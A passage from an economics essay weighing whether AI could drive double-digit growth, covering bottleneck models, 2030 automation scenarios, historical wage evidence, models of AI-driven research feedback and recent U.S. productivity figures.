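Full replacement does not guarantee fast growth either. Korinek and colleagues put the American capital stock at about 3.5 years of output, so a unit of capital now produces about 0.29 units of output a year. At that rate, the formula gives growth of only about 2 percent. To reach 30 percent, a unit of capital would have to produce 1.4 units a year, and so earn back its cost in less than nine months. A computer that could do an engineer's job might well manage this, but it would be much harder for the whole capital stock, which includes houses, roads and power stations.

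The formula also leaves out inputs that investment cannot produce, such as land. If one of these inputs is essential, investment again runs into diminishing returns. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who says that a century of growth at 3.5 percent would make the world economy about 30 times as large. He thinks reaching that size would require profound changes, because there are not enough of the resources people now use. At 15 percent a year, the economy would reach the same size in under 25 years.

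### What happens on the way to full replacement

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Either people or machines can do each task, and automating a task moves it from people to machines. The share of income that goes to capital, α, then measures how much of the economy's work machines do. In the long run:

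growth in output per person = growth in total factor productivity ÷ (1 − α)

The division accounts for the fact that higher productivity also lets the economy build more machines, which are useful in every automated task. The table is based on an assumed growth rate of 1 percent a year in total factor productivity.

| Capital's share of income | Long-run growth in output per person |
| --- | --- |
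| 40% (about today's share) | 1.7% |
| 60% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |

This model is hard to reconcile with the past. Machines have been taking over tasks for at least 200 years, so the growth rate and capital's share of income should both have been rising. But both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues use Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, to explain how automation affects growth and capital's share of income. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while sectors that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Automation has two opposite effects on capital's share. It gives machines more tasks, but it also makes those tasks so cheap that people spend less on them. If the two effects balance, capital's share can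 stay well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly everything. Growth then depends on the work that is essential and hard to improve.

### A worked example of a bottleneck

Suppose a health service needs two inputs, analysis and hands-on care, and its output is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 ÷ (1/analysis + 1/care)

If there is one unit of each, output is 1. Now suppose AI makes analysis ten times as plentiful, while care stays the same:

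2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/1) = 1.82

Ten times as much analysis raises output by 82 percent. If analysis became unlimited, the first fraction would fall to zero and output would be 2 ÷ (0 + 1) = 2. Even the best AI could therefore only double output, because patients would still be waiting for care. Spread over 15 years, that doubling is growth of 4.7 percent a year, on top of ordinary progress.

Spending shifts away from what becomes plentiful, as Baumol described. Analysis starts with half of all spending, but its share falls to one-eleventh, or about 9 percent, once it is ten times as plentiful.

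The result depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the mix of inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use for tasks. Epoch AI's growth simulations use a default equivalent to about 0.6. The table applies three elasticities to the same example.

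| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input is ten times as plentiful | Output when it is unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.6 (Epoch AI's default) | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or more, the bottleneck no longer sets an upper limit. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, according to Korinek and colleagues, so the evidence does not settle whether there is a limit. Epoch AI's default is fairly close to 0.5, so easier substitution probably explains only part of why its simulations show much more growth than other models.

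The example is also too pessimistic because it keeps the amount of care fixed. If half the workforce did the analysis and AI took over all of it, those workers could move into care. This would double the amount of care, and output would be 2 ÷ (0 + 1/2) = 4. A fourfold rise over 15 years is 9.7 percent a year. Replacing workers can therefore raise output far more than making one input cheap, as long as the workers can do the jobs that remain. But most analysts could not become nurses quickly, and some never would.

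### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios quantify the partial replacement of labour. Their model, published in September 2026, divides workers into cognitive workers and everyone else. Cognitive workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62 percent of employment, and AI can take over their tasks. AI does not affect the other workers' tasks, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Displaced cognitive workers have to search for other jobs, and wages adjust slowly.

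| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
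| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| Yearly GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

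The last two rows show the cost disease. In the extreme scenario, electricians and care workers earn a third more than they would without AI, because their work is the bottleneck.

Average wages rise in all three scenarios, though by much less than output. Firms need more capital to run the AI, and capital takes time to build, so its owners can charge more for it. In the substantial scenario, wages are about 2 percent higher than without AI, but they would be about 5.5 percent higher if firms could get any amount of capital at the old price. Wages could fall if automation saved little money on each task and new capital was very hard to get, because workers would lose tasks without gaining much from cheaper goods.

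In the extreme scenario, growth passes 10 percent while people still do most of the work. But the 15 percent growth rate applies to a transition in which AI takes over cognitive work. AI does 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and cognitive work makes up 62 percent, so fast growth could continue for some years while AI takes over the rest of the cognitive work. After that, growth would have to come from robots or faster scientific progress, and the model covers neither over that horizon.

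The scenario also requires very rapid change. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, that share would have to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years. The substantial scenario would require an eight- to ninefold rise.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

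Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they argue that double-digit growth also requires five other things:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, and nothing they want depends on messy jobs, personal contact or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
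4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

They say all five conditions must hold for double-digit growth. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But that figure understates the chance of double-digit growth, since some of the conditions seem stricter than necessary.

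Automating part of the economy could be enough to raise growth sharply. Epoch AI's simulations put growth above 20 percent with 30 percent of tasks automated, and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario passes 15 percent at the same share. The speed of automation matters more than the share of tasks automated. If the rise to 30 percent took fifteen years instead of three and a half, the same gain in output would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth.

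The condition about spending is the bottleneck argument again, and the best reply is that a bottleneck gives people a reason to invent ways around it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes this point against a growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. New ideas in the model improve all tasks alike, but real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding up production. If wages for physical work rose by a third, as they do in the extreme scenario, the reward for building a robot to do that work would rise too.

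The same essay suggests adding a stock of digital workers that investment can expand, which would ease the shortage of labour directly. These criticisms are reasonable, though the essay concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. They also apply better to bottlenecks that inventors can try to automate, such as fitting pipes, than to those they can do little about, such as customers wanting to talk to a person.

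The worry about buyers is an old one. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that a mass-market economy must decline once automation goes far enough, because workers are also the customers. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points to a result that weakens this argument. In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger:

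0.45 × 1.32 = 0.60

Workers' total income would therefore be almost the same as without AI, when they would have received 60 percent of a smaller economy. Owners of capital would have 81 percent more income than without AI.

This does not fully answer Ford, because the model deliberately leaves out slumps in demand. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay in the extreme scenario, and they might cut their spending well before the owners of capital increased theirs. Governments could make up some of the difference. Tabarrok notes that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, although fully restoring cognitive workers' combined pay would take about 9 percent of GDP.

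Cyberattacks would have to be extraordinarily destructive to hold down growth for long. If they destroyed 5 percent of output every year, the economy would be 5 percent smaller than it would otherwise be, but growth would be lower only in the year the losses began. To keep growth below 10 percent when it would otherwise be 15, losses would have to increase by more than 4 percent of output every year. Attacks seem more likely to reduce growth by making firms reluctant to give AI access to their systems, which would slow automation.

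Growth could also be fast for at least a few years without explosive progress in research. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and nearly all the growth comes from automating existing work. However, the scenario assumes that AI itself improves rapidly, and Anthropic describes self-improving AI as the likely cause. Research by AI may therefore be needed to build systems that can do so much of the work.

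Taken together, these replies leave two serious obstacles to double-digit growth before 2040: the speed of automation and the work that AI cannot do.

### The benchmark and the bet

Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say it is not a forecast. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows 4.7 percent a year. Annual growth of 16.6 percent would make it ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

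Their baseline is close to several other estimates for a world with powerful AI. Growth reaches 5.4 percent in the substantial scenario. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists and AI experts considered a world with extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. They predicted growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with 55 percent of adults in the labour force, or roughly 10 million fewer jobs.

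Most of these estimates, though they come from sceptics, would still put AI's effect on growth outside the historical range. Steam, electricity and computers each added at most about one percentage point to annual growth over any long period. Growth of 4 to 5 percent would mean AI was adding two or three percentage points. Bottlenecks are a good argument against 30 percent growth, but they do not show that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies.

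Moll has also bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Moll has staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and Andrew Ho has staked $200,000 against a combined $50,000 from the other two.

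At odds of four to one, both sides should be happy with the bet if one thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 percent and the other thinks it is below. The bet's threshold is much higher than the one in the article's claim, so if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, Moll would have been wrong about double-digit growth but would still win the bet. Growth in the extreme scenario would be just enough for him to lose.

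Official GDP may not be the best measure of such a change. Moll and Imas warn that it could miss some of AI's benefits, and Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) that theory alone cannot establish much about how full automation would affect it. So an economy could change enormously without any quarter meeting the terms of the bet.

### Earlier technologies replaced workers too

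Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks, but the economy as a whole still needed people to work with the machines. People who place AI outside the class of general-purpose technologies often cite that need as the difference. Aghion and colleagues list the spinning jenny, the steam engine, electricity and computer chips as stages in one long process of automation, and suggest that AI may be the next.

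Jones and Tonetti (2026), whose model produces the late growth explosion, also measured how much automation contributed to past American growth. They found that machines' productivity at the task level had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. AI would then continue a process that has driven growth for generations.

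Growth stayed steady in the past partly because people kept finding other work to do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how new technology displaces workers from some tasks but also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage. By their estimates, as Korinek and colleagues report them, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but made up for only about half of it from 1987 to 2017.

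Esposito and Zhang cite research on census records that found roughly 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the figure was 74 percent. These figures probably overstate how much of the work was new, because a new title may describe fairly familiar work. They still show that a list of today's tasks is a poor guide to what people will be doing in fifty years.

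The answer depends mainly on whether people would do the new tasks that AI creates. Looms could not repair other looms or keep a mill's accounts, so people did that work. But if AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, the task might never become a human job. The extreme scenario departs furthest from the historical record in assuming that AI creates no new human tasks.

### Wages in the industrial revolution

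Economists who fear that AI will hurt workers often cite the early industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Using Allen's work, Frey reported that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeats the comparison with better estimates of output and finds a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by only about 16 percent and real earnings by only about 12 percent. The gap then widened until about 1840, when output per worker had risen 1.6 times as much as earnings since 1770. It had mostly closed by 1850.

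Crafts also shows that this gap is a poor measure of how workers and owners divided the income. A wage's value to a worker depends on the prices of things like food and rent, while its real cost to an employer depends on the prices of the goods the firm sells. Cloth became cheaper relative to the things workers bought, so wages could rise slowly relative to the price of bread and much faster relative to the price of cloth. Using the prices of everything Britain produced, Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, mostly at the expense of landowners.

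These estimates depend on the choice of wage series. Allen estimates that labour's share fell to 44 percent by 1860, but Crafts notes that several other estimates agree better with his own. Crafts concludes that anyone looking for a case in which fast labour-saving progress badly reduced labour's share "must look elsewhere".

The episode is reassuring about labour's share of income, but it is weak evidence about AI that could replace most workers. Steam contributed almost nothing to British growth before 1830, so there was little rapid automation to harm workers. Nothing in this history matches the extreme scenario, in which the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent within a few years.

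### What the job figures show so far

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment should be falling in the industries and occupations where AI is most useful. So far there is little sign of this in the overall figures. Esposito and Zhang examined American job gains and losses through the first quarter of 2026 and found that existing workplaces in the industries most exposed to language models were not losing jobs any faster than those in less exposed industries.

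They do not conclude that AI has no effect on jobs. In their model, a large efficiency gain would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent if it arrived all at once, but by only about a quarter of a percent if it were spread over seven years. In the gradual case, hours would recover after about seven years. A dip that small would be very hard to find in the data, so the lack of a visible effect is consistent both with their model and with AI having no effect on employment.

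The computer era suggests that job losses from automation may appear before the gains. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about 1 million. Existing firms in industries more exposed to automation had fallen behind by 1982. New firms in those industries seem to have made up part of the loss later, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Judging computers by the early job losses would have been too pessimistic, and the same could be true of AI.

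AI's effects on jobs may appear first among young workers, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff. Korinek and colleagues describe research on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed, but they consider AI's effect on the labour market as a whole relatively muted.

None of this yet favours one of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios over another, because all three start from the same position in mid-2026 and differ little until after 2027. The unemployment rate may also be slow to reflect the difference. Tabarrok points out that when an accountant retires and a young person trains as a nurse instead of an accountant, employment shifts away from cognitive work without anyone becoming unemployed. Hiring in exposed occupations could therefore fall for several years before the unemployment rate changed much.

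## Whether AI that improves AI makes growth accelerate

Automating existing work can raise growth for years, but the boost fades once little work is left to automate. Growth would keep accelerating only if technology improved at an ever faster rate. Davidson and Karnofsky think AI could make this happen by taking over research, including the research that produces better AI. The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much of the research AI can do.

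### Feedback in earlier technologies

Earlier general-purpose technologies also helped improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Neither kind of feedback led to runaway growth. Steam engines made coal cheaper, but engineers still had to design better boilers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI could do more of the work of developing its successor than earlier general-purpose technologies could. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Davidson, Korinek and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paper is not independent of the earlier case for explosive growth or of the companies involved. They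 focus on software because developers can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take longer because factories have to make them.

They also estimate how many researchers a single company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on research work that would take a person a day:

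10 trillion ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. A workforce that large might make progress jump once, but progress will keep speeding up only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

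### A model of research feedback

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the quality of AI software, and let R be the research input, meaning the amount of research that people and machines do. Leaving out a constant, a common model of innovation is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, growth less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the technology improves. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same amount of research halves each time the technology doubles.

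When people do all the research, growth can stay steady only if research input keeps rising:

steady growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the quality of AI software lets the same chips do twice as much of it. R then rises in step with A, which gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5 = 1.41, so the next doubling takes 1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71 times as long. If β is 1.5 instead, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.71, so the next takes 1.41 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

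| Length of each doubling, in months | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |

The doublings in the first column get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The model is useful for working out whether progress would start to accelerate, but not how far it would go.

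It also assumes full automation. If AI supplies only a share s of the research input, and that input rises with A^s, growth accelerates by itself only when s × λ is greater than β. Having the input rise with A^s is already a generous assumption, because it means plentiful AI research can make up for scarce human research.

### How much harder ideas get

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). They found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of research, while density doubled about 20 times over the same period. With λ at 1, β is therefore about 4.2 ÷ 20 = 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, they put β at about 3.

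By these figures, chip research would easily meet the condition for acceleration if computers did all of it. Yet chip density doubled about every two years for decades without speeding up, probably because people remained the main input to the research. Research input grew far more slowly than chip density, rising 18-fold while chips became about a million times denser. Feedback can therefore exist for half a century without causing acceleration, even in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly.

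The comparison is imperfect because Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that adding researchers alone would bring lower returns.

For AI software, Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of λ ÷ β range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates. But the 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would fade.

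The averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 2^(−0.39) = 0.76 times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software improvement. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

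The 17-month figure is less certain than the direction. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. When research and technology have both grown steadily, we can infer only the ratio of λ to β from their history. Halving both exponents would fit that history equally well, but progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the returns to research outside steady growth among the things economists still need to measure.

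Computing power also grew quickly during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from more chips, which would make the ratio too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make it too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way.

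### Whether computing power would hold research back

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model has to test it by training one, and that takes computing power. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, ten times as many AI researchers could each run only a tenth as many experiments. The AI researchers would also run on those chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

Better software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but this may not speed up research. If experiments are informative only near the scale of the best models, and developers use all the saved compute to train more ambitious models, the experiments have to grow too. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose analysis of the limited data available suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

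However, experiments may not need to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some features of a large model from very small ones, and better research could extend those predictions. AI researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully or find methods that require fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, which seems right, since nobody has shown that small experiments will remain predictive as models grow.

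Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course, showing them only the work done up to then. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. Better choices would mean fewer wasted experiments. However, Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was known to be poor, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

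Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from trying things at scale and fixing what breaks rather than from rare flashes of insight, and uses this as evidence that AI can automate research. But if progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run, computing power becomes more important and adding AI researchers less so.

Training time is another limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more, while the model in the table soon reaches doubling times of about three months. Developers could repeatedly improve the same AI model instead of training new ones, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

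### How much AI research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from about 1 percent in March. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full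 autonomy. AI counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The company therefore used its own model to judge how much that model contributes, and nobody outside the company had checked the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. The rise within a few months is probably too large to come only from rating errors. It is less clear what 26 percent means for the speed of research, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit it.

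With the average exponents for AI software, AI would have to supply 1.01 ÷ 1.40 = 72 percent of the research input before progress accelerated by itself. A task that Claude leads isn't the same as a unit of research input, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed measure of automation, and distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. Both affect the strength of the feedback, but Anthropic's index covers only the share of tasks.

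Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one participant calculated that if coding takes half of researchers' time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then reducing coding time to zero would at most double their output.

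Anthropic's experiments suggest that choosing a research problem and deciding how to score solutions are harder to automate than finding the solutions. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

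### Whether AI progress has sped up

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

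This is a larger effect than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure: METR may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

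The best scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, even though AI wasn't doing much of the research. The change came around the time developers introduced models that reason step by step. A new method can thus produce a one-time acceleration that looks much like the start of a feedback loop. Another Epoch AI analysis found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. A test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration.

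A loop in which AI improves AI would be self-sustaining only if progress kept accelerating even after a company stopped adding staff and chips. Anthropic has kept adding both, so we can't tell from its record whether the loop would sustain itself. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached that point but are probably approaching it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

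### AI in mathematics and the sciences

AI's most impressive research results in 2026 came in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation.

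These results are strong evidence that AI can do original research, including the parts that aren't routine. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture was in a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify within a day. Such results may also take a long time to affect the economy. One of the optimisation results is a new algorithm for linear programming, which businesses use to plan routes and schedules, but existing methods already solve most practical problems quickly.

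In other sciences, AI seems to speed up some stages of research much more than others. For *AI in Science*, a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

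We would expect a growing backlog if AI helped scientists produce ideas faster than laboratories could test them. The hypotheses might also be worse, since each now takes less effort to produce. Scientists reported that they spent a lot of time checking AI's output and leaned towards safer questions. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at" still limit discovery.

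Records of actual use are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Almost all the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers and were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

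Even at face value, saving seven hours a week is a modest gain. If scientists work 40 hours, they now do in 33 hours what used to take 40, so research input rises by 21 percent. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the values for the whole American economy, a one-time rise of 21 percent eventually improves technology by about 6.6 percent (1.21^(1/3) ≈ 1.066). Growth is higher for some decades and then returns to its old rate. An invention of a method of invention therefore raises growth permanently only if ideas don't get harder to find or if the method keeps improving.

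### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

AI could improve much faster without the economy doing the same. Chip density grew by about 40 percent a year for decades, yet information technology added only about 0.9 percentage points to yearly American growth between 1974 and 2000. For a faster pace of AI research to produce explosive economic growth, several other things have to happen:

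1. AI's progress has to extend from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended and physical work.
2. AI has to speed up research outside computing, including the experiments.
3. Firms have to turn the discoveries into products and build the equipment to make them.
4. Other firms and consumers have to adopt the products, and regulators have to approve some of them.

The research model shows how much depends on the second step. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology across the economy grows in the long run at about a third of the growth rate of research input. The table applies that rule to three growth rates.

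| Yearly growth in research input across the economy | Long-run yearly growth in technology |
| --- | --- |
| 4% (roughly the past rate) | 1.3% |
| 15% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 26% |

The last row does not require AI progress to accelerate. If AI could do every part of research in every field and its capacity doubled each year, growth could be explosive even as ideas got harder to find, with technology improving by 26 percent a year. But if every discovery also needs a laboratory experiment, and laboratory capacity grows by 4 percent a year, doubling the number of AI researchers leaves growth near 1.3 percent.

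The outcome will probably fall between these cases and differ by field. AI could do nearly all the work of designing a new algorithm, but a new drug has to be tested in cell cultures, animals and patients, and a new material has to survive years of use. Aghion and colleagues show that bottlenecks like these can prevent explosive growth even if AI automates the rest of research. They also describe how AI could slow innovation. If it helps rivals take over an inventor's market, firms may invest less in the human research that discovery still needs.

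Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is generally more capable than people might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation all take time. They make a stronger case for a rapid acceleration in AI software than in the whole economy.

The wider feedback loop that Davidson describes, in which extra output pays for more research, could eventually connect the two. Spending some of that output on chips would also ease the shortage of computing power that may hold back software. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson, Korinek and two co-authors, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth despite some bottlenecks. But nobody has yet estimated from data whether this wider loop would sustain itself. It would also run more slowly than the software loop, at least at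 first, because chip factories take years to build.

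## What the productivity statistics show so far

U.S. productivity growth has picked up while AI has spread. Output per hour in business grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. It had grown 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent during the computer-driven surge of 1996 to 2004, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). Total factor productivity, which should reflect better technology more directly, has grown much less, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to either.

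### Two measures that disagree

The official figures for output per hour come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover nonfarm businesses. The other column comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which covers all businesses and adjusts for how intensively they use their workers and machines. Quarterly figures are annual rates.

| Period | Output per hour | Adjusted total factor productivity |
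| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.0% | – |
| 2025 | 2.1% | – |
| 2025, third quarter | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 2026, first quarter | 0.8% | −2.1% |
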